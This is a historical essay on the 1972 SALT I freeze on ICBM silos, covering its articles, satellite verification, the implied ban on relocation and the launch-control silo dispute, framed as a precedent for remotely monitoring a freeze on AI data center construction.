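# The SALT I freeze on new and relocated missile silos, and whether a data center freeze could be monitored the same way

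## What the 1972 agreement froze

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union about their long-range nuclear weapons. They began in November 1969 and produced two agreements, together known as SALT I, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement, which ran for five years, stopped both countries from starting to build more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

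The Interim Agreement gave neither side the right to send inspectors. Each government monitored the other with its own satellites and other remote sensors, and raised any doubts in a private joint commission. This makes the agreement an obvious precedent for anyone who wants to freeze construction of large AI data centers and expects to have to monitor the freeze remotely.

### Missiles, launchers and the count in 1972

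An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a land-based missile with the range to reach the other superpower's territory. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) defines that range as more than the shortest distance between the northeastern edge of the US mainland and the northwestern edge of the Soviet mainland. Seven years later SALT II, the follow-on treaty, set the threshold at 5,500 kilometers (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

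The freeze covered both silo launchers and "soft pads" for ICBMs. A silo launcher is the hardened underground shaft and equipment used to fire the missile. Soft pads, which held some older missiles, are launch sites with little protection against a nearby nuclear explosion.

The two sides counted launchers rather than missiles. The Congressional Research Service (1982) later explained that even empty launchers have to count, because a country that withdrew missiles but left their silos standing could secretly put other missiles into them. A cautious opponent would therefore want the silos eliminated too. To eliminate a silo, crews remove the cables and wires, cut the power connections, destroy the structure and fill in what is left.

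On the day the agreement was signed, the United States had 1,054 operational ICBM launchers and none under construction. The Soviet Union had about 1,618 operational or under active construction. Secretary of State William Rogers gave both figures in the letter submitting the agreements to Nixon (U.S. Department of State, 1972). The Arms Control Association calls all 1,618 "silos", but the total included soft pads. The Soviet figure was an American estimate. The two governments agreed on a data base of their forces only later, for SALT II. Neither number appears in the Interim Agreement, which sets ceilings for submarines but not for ICBM launchers.

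That count had been climbing fast. In a memorandum, K. Wayne Smith of the National Security Council staff put the Soviet total for 1968 at 900 ICBM launchers and projected between 1,100 and 1,500 by 1970, according to the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016). The American total was 1,054 in both 1969 and 1972. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Henry Kissinger's office, written to help officials defend the agreements, stated that the United States had no intention of building more land-based missiles. On paper, then, the freeze did not require the Americans to give up anything they wanted. The same notes acknowledged that the Soviets might not have planned to build more either, but the agreement now barred them from doing so for five years.

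### No new starts

Under Article I the parties promised not to start construction of additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972.

The date was a compromise of sorts. *SALT -- Verification Panel Meeting, 9 February*, a February 1972 memorandum to Kissinger (Odeen and Sonnenfeldt 1972), reported that the Americans had proposed a cutoff of 31 July 1971. The Soviets wanted 31 July 1972 or the day the agreements took effect, whichever came later. For ICBMs, the extra year would matter only if the Soviets had started building new silos in the meantime. Soviet negotiators hinted that they had not, and whether they had was the first intelligence issue the memorandum listed for the meeting.

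In practice the freeze began before the date in the text. On 6 May 1972 Vladimir Semenov, the head of the Soviet delegation, offered to observe both agreements from the day they were signed, and the Americans accepted on 20 May. From the signing on 26 May, neither side was to do anything the agreement would forbid once in force, unless one of them gave notice that it would not ratify. Rogers also read the article as barring either side from resuming previously suspended work on a launcher.

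The agreement's eight short articles left some questions open, so the delegations attached statements of differing legal weight. An agreed statement is an interpretation that both parties accept and are bound by. The heads of the delegations initialed the agreed statements on 26 May. A unilateral statement is one party's declared interpretation, which the other has not accepted. A common understanding, the intermediate form, was a position that one delegation stated and the other confirmed aloud. The promise to observe the freeze from signature took this form. American officials had argued that winter over how formal the interpretations should be. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt recorded that the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted them as formal as possible, with initials, while others thought a statement at a plenary meeting would be enough.

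A unilateral statement achieves little, as one that Semenov made on 17 May shows. He declared that if America's NATO allies enlarged their missile submarine fleets, the Soviet Union would have the right to enlarge its own. Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, rejected this on 24 May, and again after Semenov repeated it on 26 May. Both positions went into the record, but the claim bound nobody, except perhaps the Soviet side.

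Article I was workable only with two of the agreed statements. One allowed each side to finish launchers that were under active construction on the date of signature. The Americans had none, so this was a concession to the Soviets, who would otherwise have had to abandon half-built silos. It also meant that an observer who found a building site in 1973 could not call it a violation without knowing what had been there on 26 May 1972. The allowance had no expiry date of its own. By November 1975 American negotiators were proposing to resolve this by treating every launcher that had been operational or under active construction at signature as operational from 3 October 1977, according to a working draft of SALT II in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*.

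The other statement dealt with test and training launchers, which the freeze did not count. An unlimited exemption would have made Article I easy to evade, since a silo built for "testing" can hold a missile like any other. So the parties agreed not to increase the number of these launchers significantly, and to build or convert ICBM launchers at test ranges only for testing and training. They put no figure on "significantly" in 1972, but the 1975 draft defined a significant increase as 15 percent or more. Rogers told Nixon that a party could also build test and training launchers at operational missile sites. A new silo in the middle of a missile field was therefore not automatically a breach. SALT II later banned converting test launchers into ordinary ones.

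### Changes within the frozen total

Article II forbade converting launchers for "light" ICBMs, or for older types that either side had deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern "heavy" ICBMs. In 1972 the only modern heavy missile was the Soviet SS-9. The light ones were the American Minuteman and the Soviet SS-11 and SS-13, and the older types were the American Titan and the Soviet SS-7 and SS-8. Because Article I banned new launchers and Article II banned these conversions, the Soviet Union could not have more SS-9 launchers than it already had in service or under construction. The Americans cared a good deal about this limit, although the two delegations never agreed on the boundary between "light" and "heavy".

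The freeze limited the number of silos but put few limits on the missiles inside them. Article IV allowed either side to modernize and replace its missiles and launchers, subject to the rest of the agreement, and another agreed statement barred both sides from significantly enlarging the silos. The United States was already converting Minuteman silos to take the newer Minuteman III, and Rogers assured Nixon that this could continue.

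The agreement let each country trade old launchers for new ones in only one way. Under Article III and its Protocol, a country could build up its submarine missile force beyond a base level if it gave up older launchers. The Soviet Union had a base of 740 launch tubes on nuclear-powered submarines and a ceiling of 950, and the United States had a base of 656 and a ceiling of 710. Each Soviet tube beyond the 740th had to replace either an ICBM launcher of a pre-1964 type or a tube on an older submarine. The Soviets had to begin dismantling the old launcher no later than the day the replacement submarine started its sea trials, and to finish in "the shortest possible agreed period of time".

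### Checking, consultation and exit

Article V allowed each party to use its "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, to check the other's compliance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors. Rogers gave the example of a satellite in orbit, which neither side could lawfully disturb while it was checking compliance. Each also promised not to impede the other's observation by deliberate concealment.

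The third promise did not require either side to change its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so a country that had always covered its building work could keep doing so. To prove a violation, the other side would have to show that the concealment was deliberate and that it departed from earlier practice, and both are hard to establish by satellite.

Article VI of the Interim Agreement referred questions to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), a joint US-Soviet body created by the ABM Treaty. The two governments set it up by a memorandum signed in Geneva on 21 December 1972, according to a note to the journal text *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics-United States; Salt II Treaty and Related Documents* (1979). Until then, their negotiators and diplomats were to handle any complaints. As Rogers described the process, one side would raise a question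 based on its satellite observations, and the other could volunteer information to clear the matter up. The commission would also consider situations that were merely ambiguous and write the procedures for dismantling old launchers.

The Standing Consultative Commission was a forum for discussion, with no authority to inspect sites or rule that a country had cheated. It met in private. The CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* is the record of one meeting, which the Americans classified secret. The American and Soviet sides, called "components", spent part of it discussing whether the final page of some protocols should have a signature block for the commissioners.

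Article VII committed the parties to keep negotiating, and Article VIII limited the agreement to five years unless a more complete agreement replaced it sooner. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests", and it had to say what those events were. The agreement entered into force on 3 October 1972 and was due to lapse on 3 October 1977. In September 1977, with SALT II still unfinished, the United States and the Soviet Union each declared that it would continue to act consistently with the agreement's terms after they expired, as long as the other did too. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment reprinted both declarations in a 1981 study, in the chapter *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*.

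### Why a silo could not move

Article I of the Interim Agreement in effect banned relocating silos, although the word "relocation" does not occur in the agreement. If the Soviet Union had wanted to replace a silo with one in another region, farther from American submarines, it would have had to start building a fixed ICBM launcher after the freeze date. That was forbidden even if it gave up the old silo. In its account of the agreement, which accompanies the text in the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement*, the US government likewise states that the rule against new starts "in effect, also bars relocation of existing launchers."

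A lawyer could have argued that the agreement allowed silos to be relocated. Article I bans starting construction of "additional" launchers, and Article IV permits the "replacement" of launchers as well as missiles. On this reading, a new silo that replaces an old one is not additional, because the total is unchanged.

The agreement's wording mostly counts against that argument. Article IV is subject to the other articles. Where the negotiators wanted to let a country replace an old launcher with a new one elsewhere, they wrote a procedure with a trigger and a deadline, and the new launcher had to be on a submarine. They wrote no such procedure for replacing one land-based launcher with another. American analysts also applied the strict reading to their own country. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that if the Interim Agreement were still being observed, the United States could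 put the MX, a large new missile, in modified Minuteman silos but not in new ones. Still, the agreement only implied the ban on new replacement silos, and the ban held because neither side chose to test it.

The practical case for the ban on relocating silos is stronger than the textual one. If a country with 1,000 silos starts digging a replacement for one of them, a foreign satellite will photograph 1,000 finished silos and a new hole, just as it would if the country were building a 1,001st. At that point, the only difference is a promise to destroy an old silo later. If the new silo is finished first, the country has 1,001 usable launchers until crews have wrecked the old one beyond easy repair and the other side is satisfied that they have. Removing the missile from the old silo does not help much, because another could be put in. If the country moves fifty silos at once, the temporary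 surplus is fifty, and nothing physical prevents it from stopping halfway and keeping both sets.

A rule that allowed relocation would require the observer to match each new hole with a particular old silo, then track both until the old silo was gone. Under a ban on starts, the observer only has to find the new hole. But the owner can no longer move its silos away from a vulnerable area, or close a badly placed missile field and rebuild it elsewhere. Both governments accepted these limits in 1972. They took on the harder job of matching old launchers to new ones only for submarines.

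SALT II made the inferred ban on relocation an explicit rule. Article IV(1) of the 1979 treaty repeats the ban on starting additional fixed ICBM launchers, and Article IV(2) adds: "Each Party undertakes not to relocate fixed ICBM launchers." The clause was already close to final in the draft of November 1975. Semenov tabled language for it on 12 November, so the Soviets were evidently not resisting it. The draft gives no reason for the clause. One likely reason is that SALT II, unlike SALT I, set an overall ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers, due to fall to 2,250, and let each side choose its own mix. Moving a silo need not raise the total, so a government might have argued that it was free to move silos as long as it stayed below the limit. The treaty never entered into force. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of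 Afghanistan, but the United States was still keeping to the treaty's limits when the Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1981.

### What the freeze left out

The agreement did not cover bombers. According to Kissinger's briefing notes, the Soviets wanted to count every American aircraft that could deliver a nuclear weapon to their territory, including tactical aircraft in Europe, but not their own medium-range missiles that could hit Western Europe. The Americans refused. Leaving bombers out suited the United States, which had about 450 B-52s against roughly 190 Soviet heavy bombers.

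The agreement also did not limit warheads. Both countries could still fit their missiles with MIRVs, several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target. According to the briefing notes, the two sides failed to agree on a MIRV limit because of verification. The United States had proposed to limit testing and deployment, which it thought it could observe. The Soviets proposed to limit production and deployment but would not accept the on-site inspection that a production limit would need. This is one side's account, and the same notes list the American lead in MIRVs as one of the agreement's attractions.

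The freeze's most important omission for monitoring was mobile launchers, vehicles that carry an ICBM and can fire it from more than one place. The United States objected that they would be hard to verify. It wanted the freeze to cover all ICBM launchers, which would have kept both sides from deploying mobile ones, since neither had any yet. In early 1972 the Soviets were offering to freeze only silos. They eventually agreed to include soft pads but not mobile launchers, arguing that a freeze should not apply to weapons that did not yet exist. They also opposed banning mobile launchers in a later treaty.

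On 20 May 1972, six days before the signing, the American delegation withdrew its demand for an explicit ban. Instead, it stated unilaterally that the United States would consider the deployment of operational land-mobile ICBM launchers during the agreement "as inconsistent with the objectives of that Agreement". According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the statement was meant to warn Moscow that deploying the mobile version of the SS-16 missile would give Washington legitimate grounds for ending the agreement. The Americans did not mean to rule out a mobile missile of their own permanently.

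By 1981 the United States was planning a system that made it harder to say what counted as a "fixed" launcher. One scheme for the MX would have placed the missiles among a larger number of protective shelters, so that an attacker would not know which ones to hit. The Soviets maintained that every shelter was a fixed ICBM launcher. The Americans replied that a shelter on its own did not count, because it could not launch a missile without a separate launcher carrying the power supplies, communications and other support equipment. Building a new shelter would therefore have violated SALT II's version of the freeze under the Soviet reading but not the American one.

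## Counting silos by satellite

The 1972 negotiators limited launchers largely because American photo interpreters could count them in satellite images but had no comparable way to count missiles. A silo is large and fixed in place, while a missile can be kept in a factory, a depot or another silo. The US government took several years to settle on this approach, and its first attempt at a freeze relied on inspectors.

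### From inspectors to cameras

On 21 January 1964, in a message to a disarmament conference in Geneva, President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on the numbers and characteristics of their strategic nuclear vehicles, offensive and defensive. Washington was divided over how to check a freeze, according to the official history of the Johnson years by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), which drafted such proposals for the US. The agency was more willing than the CIA or the Defense Department to rely on American intelligence alone. In August 1964 American diplomats presented terms that included on-site inspections, but they did not specify how many, partly as a bargaining tactic and partly because the departments still disagreed.

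The Soviets objected that this meant excessive inspection. Their ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, hinted privately that some agreement might be possible if the Americans dropped the demand, but he made no counteroffer. The bigger obstacle was probably that the United States was far ahead in 1964, and a freeze would have preserved its lead. Perry (1977), a Rand Corporation researcher, judged in *Breakout Warning*, a top-secret study for the agency, that the Soviets were so far behind, and this was so widely known, that the proposal had no real chance.

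Still, the Soviets did dislike inspections, especially the kind needed to count missiles. In the 1962 disarmament talks, they were willing to let inspectors visit declared factories and watch weapons being destroyed, but they refused to allow searches for undeclared factories or hidden stocks. A limit on missiles would have required such searches, because a finished missile can be kept in any building long enough to hold it.

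In 1965 the agency began to argue inside the government that satellites could adequately check limits on the numbers and kinds of missile launchers. By 1967 Johnson had accepted this as a basis for informal talks with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. That March the Americans proposed talks with Moscow on launcher limits that each side would check for itself, but they got no reply.

The CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff still had doubts. But according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history, the Joint Chiefs opposed relying on unilateral intelligence "at least unless the agreement was limited to fixed land-based systems". So even the sceptics were more comfortable with the kind of launcher that Article I later froze. In September 1967 Deputy Under Secretary of State Foy Kohler drafted a proposal, again without inspectors, to allow no more offensive missile launchers than those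 already operational or under construction. His superiors took no formal action on it, but the 1972 freeze on ICBM launchers followed much the same formula.

The National Security Council accepted reliance on national means of verification in August 1968. It also told American negotiators to try for inspections of selected sites where photographs left doubt. The Soviets rejected these inspections in 1970. According to Perry, they would discuss only a clause that let one side request an inspection and the other refuse it.

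### What the cameras delivered

The United States flew two kinds of photographic satellite for most of the 1960s. CORONA, which first succeeded in August 1960, photographed large areas to find targets. GAMBIT, which followed in 1963, took close-ups of a small number of them. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* (2022), interpreters located a site on CORONA film, then used GAMBIT film to estimate what the weapons there could do.

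By Perry's figures, the early CORONA cameras could distinguish objects about eight meters across under ideal conditions. That was enough to find a large construction site but not to describe the equipment in it. GAMBIT's best resolution was about 50 centimeters in 1967 and 1968, and by 1970 interpreters could routinely make out objects of about 45 centimeters. HEXAGON, first launched in June 1971, combined wide coverage with high resolution. It photographed a strip some 300 miles wide at a resolution of about 75 centimeters, whereas a GAMBIT frame was about five miles across.

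Satellite photography was slow and intermittent. The satellites dropped their film to Earth in capsules, and in CORONA's early years transporting and processing it could take several days before interpreters in Washington saw it. The cameras also needed daylight and clear skies, and cloud covers about 60 percent of the Soviet Union on average. In the late 1960s there was roughly one launch a month, and launches were becoming less frequent as each satellite lasted longer. Perry expected that in the late 1970s GAMBIT would be in orbit for about 120 days a year and HEXAGON for about 180. Recently there had been only 60 to 90 days a year with neither in orbit, spread over short, scattered stretches.

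Such gaps matter much less for a silo than for a truck. To build a silo, crews dig a deep shaft, pile up or haul away the earth, lay a road for heavy vehicles and fence the site. If one satellite misses the work, the next can photograph the marks it leaves. Interpreters also knew what Soviet missile sites usually looked like, which they called a "signature". Silos required what Perry called "rearranging large chunks of landscape", and he warned that the usual early signs might never appear for a weapon that did not.

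He estimated that a new ICBM took four to eight years to develop and deploy, including designing and testing the missile and preparing its launch sites. He worried most about weapons that a country could prepare in secret and then deploy in nine months or less. The delay in noticing a new silo depended on when the next satellite flew, whether the site was clear of cloud and how soon the film came down, which suggests weeks or a few months in most cases. The American count of 1972 is some evidence that this was fast enough, since it included Soviet launchers still under construction.

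In July 1971 American officials also disagreed about whether to classify a half-built silo by its operational status or by its "external completion", according to The Space Review. Satellite photographs could show external completion directly, but operational status required a judgment about what was going on inside the silo.

For a freeze on new construction, wide coverage was more valuable than very fine detail, and a budget fight in 1969 turned partly on this. The Nixon administration canceled HEXAGON that spring to save money. The CIA objected, and its analyst Roland Inlow pointed out that the American SALT proposals all assumed the large-scale search photography that HEXAGON was meant to supply. Nixon restored HEXAGON and canceled the Manned Orbiting Laboratory instead, a crewed station designed to take extremely sharp pictures of specific targets. (The laboratory also had a technical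 fault that would have blurred its pictures.)

Silos do not seem to have strained the system. The National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, was planning about four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT missions a year. It estimated that monitoring a SALT agreement would, at worst, raise that to six of each and cost an extra $144 million. The extra HEXAGONs were for searching built-up areas twice every six months for mobile missile defenses, and the extra GAMBITs were for looking at naval weapons every two months.

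### Why analysts would assert a negative

To check a ban on new starts, an intelligence agency must be able to say that nothing new has appeared anywhere in a very large country. American analysts were already doing so four years before the freeze. They wrote in a 1968 intelligence report, "No new ICBM complexes have been established in the USSR during the past year." According to a CIA history quoted in The Space Review, they were confident that CORONA photography would have disclosed any ICBM there.

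This argument is sound only if the search would very probably have found the thing if it were there. Repeated passes help a great deal. Suppose that each pass over a site has a 40 percent chance of a clear view, roughly what 60 percent cloud cover implies, and that the passes are independent. Five passes in a row would all fail about 8 percent of the time (0.6 to the fifth power), and ten about 0.6 percent of the time. In practice the passes are not fully independent, since a cloudy week or a dark northern winter can spoil many of them together. But a building site is there for many months, so satellites have many chances to see it.

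The 1968 sentence covered only new complexes, meaning whole missile bases, and did not rule out more silos at existing ones. The Soviet force was still growing quickly. The analysts could be confident about where the Soviets were building without claiming that construction had stopped.

Their confidence also depended on knowing what to look for. In the 1970s American satellites photographed underground grain stores in the Soviet Union for several years, including during construction, but no interpreter identified them correctly until emigrants explained what they were. Perry used the case to argue that a builder could probably keep analysts from remarking on a site by making it look ordinary. This possibility is less alarming for standard missile silos, whose appearance analysts had studied for years, than for a new kind of facility.

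### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring is the photographing, measuring and counting that intelligence agencies do. Verification is the ultimately political judgment of whether the other side is complying well enough. Harris's *Breakout Part I*, another Rand draft for the disarmament agency, adopted the agency's definition of verification as "the process of assessing compliance" with arms control agreements.

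An analyst can report that a new shaft has appeared beside a missile field and how wide it is. Officials must then decide whether it is a launcher, whether Article I forbids it, and whether the evidence justifies an accusation. American officials soon faced these questions about new Soviet silos that turned out to be for launch control.

The Joint Chiefs' complaints in the spring of 1968 show that verification can be disputed even when monitoring is good. The Chiefs argued that relying on satellites alone meant assuming, without proof, that the United States would detect a violation early enough to respond. Whether it would also depends on how much damage the violation would do and how long the response would take, so sharper photographs would not settle the question. They added that accusing Moscow on satellite evidence alone would compromise the whole collection system.

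In May 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, proposed getting around the secrecy with an openly acknowledged satellite built only for checking treaties, whose findings could support a public challenge. The administration did not take up the proposal. Under SALT I the United States could therefore learn of a violation from sources it was unwilling to discuss in public. The private meetings of the Standing Consultative Commission only partly eased this problem.

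Harris also worried that negotiators would be tempted to limit whatever they could verify, even if something else mattered more to the strategic balance. He quoted the agency's observation that a limit on the number of launchers is easier to monitor than a limit on the type of warhead they carry. The 1972 agreement fits his description fairly well, although the American lead in MIRVs gave Washington another reason not to limit warheads.

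### What the photographs did not show

Satellite photographs could not show what was inside a silo once its lid was shut. Analysts could infer which missile it held from the layout of the site and from what they had seen delivered or tested. They reported the number of places from which the Soviets could fire an ICBM.

A missile's size and performance were even harder to determine. American analysts learned much of what they knew from telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends to the ground during a test flight, so they had to wait for the tests. They could not establish the SS-19's volume until flight testing was well under way. In 1969 American planners wanted to control throw-weight, the load a missile can carry. The Space Review reports that John Meceda, an Air Force captain who followed their work for the National Reconnaissance Office, noted that they had not indicated how anyone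 could verify a limit on it.

Missile production was almost invisible from above. Perry noted that the Soviet Union had many large "light industry" buildings, where nearly any activity short of field testing could go on under a roof. According to a summary by Harris, released in the same file, American estimates of SS-16 and SS-20 missile production came mainly from intercepted communications. The Soviets could reduce what the Americans learned this way by encrypting their messages or saying less. A treaty that limited the missiles themselves would have depended on this kind of evidence, whereas the Soviets had much less control over whether satellites photographed their silos.

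Perry wrote that the United States refused to include MIRVs in the agreement because it could not verify a limit on them by national technical means. Kissinger's office had blamed the Soviets for the omission.

Photographs also could not reveal intentions, and interpreters sometimes could not tell what a site was for. By 1977 they had a growing list of Soviet "enigmas", including a facility nicknamed "Peanuts" that remained unexplained after several years of photographs.

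### Contemporary doubts

The people who ran the satellites were among the first to worry that others overestimated what the satellites could do. During the SALT negotiations, one officer at the National Reconnaissance Office wrote that the office's representative in the American verification group needed to "temper the optimism" about the systems. Another complained of "patent optimism" in the drafts the group was reviewing.

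Perry set out the doubts most fully in 1977. He concluded that the satellites were adequate for checking the existing agreements, as long as nobody interfered with them and concealment did not increase. But concealment had already increased. Soviet trackers had learned to tell GAMBIT from HEXAGON by their orbits, and crews left some equipment in view of HEXAGON but covered or removed it before GAMBIT came over. The Americans once put a GAMBIT into an orbit normally used by HEXAGON, and it photographed things the Soviets had previously hidden. A crew can cover a piece of equipment for an hour but can do little to hide a missile field.

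His larger fear was "breakout", a deployment meant to change the strategic balance before the other side could respond. In one version, the Soviets would secretly build and store missiles that needed little site preparation, then deploy them while American coverage was interrupted. Moving to fewer, better satellites had made the Americans more vulnerable to an interruption. In the late 1960s a CORONA cost about $10 million in orbit and the next launch was usually weeks away. HEXAGON cost roughly ten times as much, and by 1977 the plan was to launch one or two a year. The Americans had very little in reserve, and Perry estimated that creating a manufacturing line for suitable replacements from scratch would take two to four years.

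Much of this was conjecture about what a determined opponent might do, and the study had not gone through Rand's usual peer review. Perry thought American satellites would probably detect the late stages of a breakout if they were working normally and the weapons were recognizable. He did not argue that the Soviets could dig a new field of silos undetected by working satellites. But he doubted that the methods of 1972 would be enough for the weapons of the 1980s, and thought the United States might have to demand on-site inspection.

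## The dispute over Soviet launch-control silos

In 1973 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union was building additional silos, of an unfamiliar design, at some of its ICBM launch sites. If the Soviets meant to put missiles in them, they had broken Article I, the central rule of the freeze, about a year after signing it. The Soviets said the silos were hardened launch-control facilities, underground posts from which crews would fire the missiles in other silos. In early 1977 the United States accepted this explanation and closed the question.

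The official account, from a State Department report of July 1979, adds little to that. The report appears in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Partly declassified papers from President Gerald Ford's White House provide much of the missing detail.

### What the Soviets were building

American analysts called the new structures III-X silos. Kissinger (1975), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, a briefing paper for Ford, traced them to before the freeze. When the two sides signed in May 1972, the Soviets were building a number of large new silos, and the Americans assumed all were for missiles. Some began to look like control centers only as the work went on. William Colby, the director of the CIA, told Ford that the Americans had counted some of these early ones in the agreement. The American estimate of about 1,618 Soviet launchers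 therefore probably included a few silos the Soviets never intended to arm.

The number of III-X silos is less certain. Two sources give a figure of 150, one as a projection and the other as a count. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1975), Colby reached it by assuming that the Soviets would eventually build one control silo for each group of missile silos. Kissinger told the same meeting that the number was small compared with the whole Soviet force. Three years later, the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study from a conservative research institute, described "some 150" silos as under construction in 1973, at missile fields along the trans-Siberian railway. The study appears to have treated the projection as a count. Even as a projection, the figure mattered, because 150 extra launchers would have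 enlarged the Soviet ICBM force by about 9 percent.

From above, the new silos looked much like missile silos. The Heritage Foundation described them as cylindrical, with "blow-away" doors and the kind of suspension equipment found in launchers. The suspension equipment is weak evidence that they were meant for missiles, since a control post that has to survive a nuclear attack needs protection from shock as much as a missile does. The doors were harder to explain. Kissinger noted that they opened quickly, which is essential for launching a missile but has no obvious use in a control post.

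Other features suggested that the new silos were for launch control. Communication lines ran to them. The Soviets had put in tunnels, underground buildings and a great deal of electronic equipment, according to General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All the new silos except those begun before the agreement stood near older control centers. Colby thought the Soviets might have begun building them closer after 1972 to make their purpose clearer to the Americans.

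By 19 July 1973, the Soviets had already claimed that the silos were for command and control. *SALT Intelligence*, a memorandum to Kissinger of that date, refers to the claim (Odeen, 1973). The CIA had spent the previous few days considering whether anyone could verify it, whether the Soviets could do something that would rule out using the silos as launchers, and whether they could mark the silos as control facilities in a way that satellites would detect early in the 18 to 24 months of construction. The CIA's answers are redacted, but the questions show that the agency already doubted whether photographs of a half-built silo would be enough.

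### From a finding to a complaint

The American government had set up a committee to handle such questions before it had an agreement to monitor. According to a January 1976 White House paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, this committee of senior officials, the Verification Panel, existed before the talks opened in 1969, and the Americans proposed a joint forum for compliance questions in the second week of the talks. Kissinger chaired the panel. Its members came from the State Department, the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs, the CIA, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the National Security Council staff, according to the Department of Defense's official history.

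A suspicious finding went first to intelligence analysts, who compared it with the text of the agreement. An interagency group then reviewed the evidence and recommended what to do, and the president decided whether to raise the matter with Moscow. The same officials continued to guide the American delegates during the discussion. Under President Carter, the Special Coordination Committee took over the interagency group's role. This review process gave several departments, and finally the president, a chance to drop a question.

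No written criteria governed which queries to raise, and the choice was largely ad hoc. Robert Buchheim, who headed the American side of the Standing Consultative Commission in 1979, told the senators that a query had to relate to a term of an existing agreement. He thought common sense also ruled out anything trivial, anything that would compromise intelligence sources, and anything that would take more collection effort than it was worth.

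The United States first raised the silos with the Soviet Union in an exchange of notes, although the commission was available by then. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*, a list of the commission's meetings, shows a first session from 30 May to 5 July 1973 and three more by the end of October 1974. But Sidney Graybeal, Buchheim's predecessor, testified that the Americans raised no compliance questions there until a special session in early 1975. He said the Americans had requested the session and the Soviets had agreed to it without difficulty. The silos were one of four subjects the Americans raised at that session, about a year and a half after Odeen's memorandum.

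At the special session, the American delegates said they would be satisfied if, in future, the Soviets destroyed the old control centers and redesigned the doors so they could not open quickly. Neither request would have required an inspector, and a satellite could probably have confirmed that both had been met. The Soviets answered, much as they had in their notes, that American satellites could already confirm that the silos were not for launching missiles. Kissinger told the National Security Council that the Soviets had not been very responsive. He added that the United States had asked only for clarification and had not alleged a violation.

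### Could the silos have fired missiles?

When the council met on 5 March 1975, its members were more worried about Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favored strong defense budgets, than about the silos. Jackson was holding hearings on Soviet compliance, and Kissinger believed the senator wanted evidence to use against the Vladivostok accord, the outline for SALT II that Ford and Brezhnev had reached in November 1974.

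By Colby's account, Jackson did not dispute that the Soviets had built the silos for launch control, but he asked how the government could prove that they would never use them as launchers. Carl Duckett, another CIA official, said that Jackson was also demanding proof that no missile was inside, "something we can't get." Colby agreed that the government could not prove what the Soviets would do in the future.

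He also described the worst case, in which the Soviets would build one such silo for every group, then tear out the equipment and install missiles. The conversion would take about six months and could add about 150 launchers. Ford asked whether the United States would not detect a conversion that took that long. Censors have removed the replies from the minutes.

Judging from what else is known about the satellites, they would very probably have detected a large conversion program. Six months was longer than the gaps in coverage at the time. Much of the work would have been underground, but crews would have had to remove the old equipment and bring in missiles at the surface, at 150 sites. A single conversion might have escaped notice, but one more missile in a force of 1,600 would have made no difference. The Heritage Foundation, otherwise a harsh critic of the government, conceded that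 the Soviets were unlikely to risk installing 150 illegal missiles because they would have known that the Americans would notice.

General Brown argued that if the Soviets were disguising launchers as control centers, they were spending an enormous amount on the disguise. This is good evidence that the silos were control centers in 1975, but it doesn't fully answer Jackson's point, because an expensive control center could still be converted into a launcher later.

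The old control centers are more relevant to that point. A group of missiles needs a control post to receive its launch orders. If the Soviets had demolished the old post, they could not have put a missile in the new one without finding another way to control the missiles around it. While both posts stood, the Soviets had a spare silo at each site. This resembled the temporary surplus created by relocating a launcher, and it explains why the Americans asked for the demolition. Three years later the Heritage Foundation complained that the State Department's public report did not address whether the Soviets had properly dismantled the old centers. The complaint was fair, and the department's longer 1979 report did not address the question either.

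The foundation's description of the Soviet defense was less well supported. It wrote that the Soviets had called the silos control facilities "for testing and training purposes", and it linked this to the exemption that allowed test and training launchers at operational sites. Neither Kissinger nor the State Department reported such a claim. The Soviets did not need the exemption, because they said the silos were not launchers.

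Ford's advisers wanted to protect the Vladivostok accord, so they had an interest in finding no violation, as Kissinger's paper openly states. But Duckett told the meeting that the CIA had always believed the silos were launch-control facilities, and nobody there, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued otherwise.

### Arguing in private

The public knew almost nothing of this exchange. Under paragraph 8 of its regulations, which took effect on 30 May 1973, the commission had to conduct its proceedings in private and could publish them only with the express consent of both commissioners. Graybeal told the senators that the rule did not bind the governments. He said the Americans had made clear during the drafting that no commissioner could stop the United States from publishing if it decided to.

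Both men defended the rule, mainly because it let the two sides speak bluntly. Buchheim said that the word "cheating" came up in the commission, and that the Soviets would tolerate being spoken to in nearly any way in a confidential setting, but not being accused "out in the street." Graybeal added that the delegates could discuss an ambiguous situation without outsiders immediately concluding that the agreements were failing. The silos were a good example, since they looked like a breach of the central rule and almost certainly were not.

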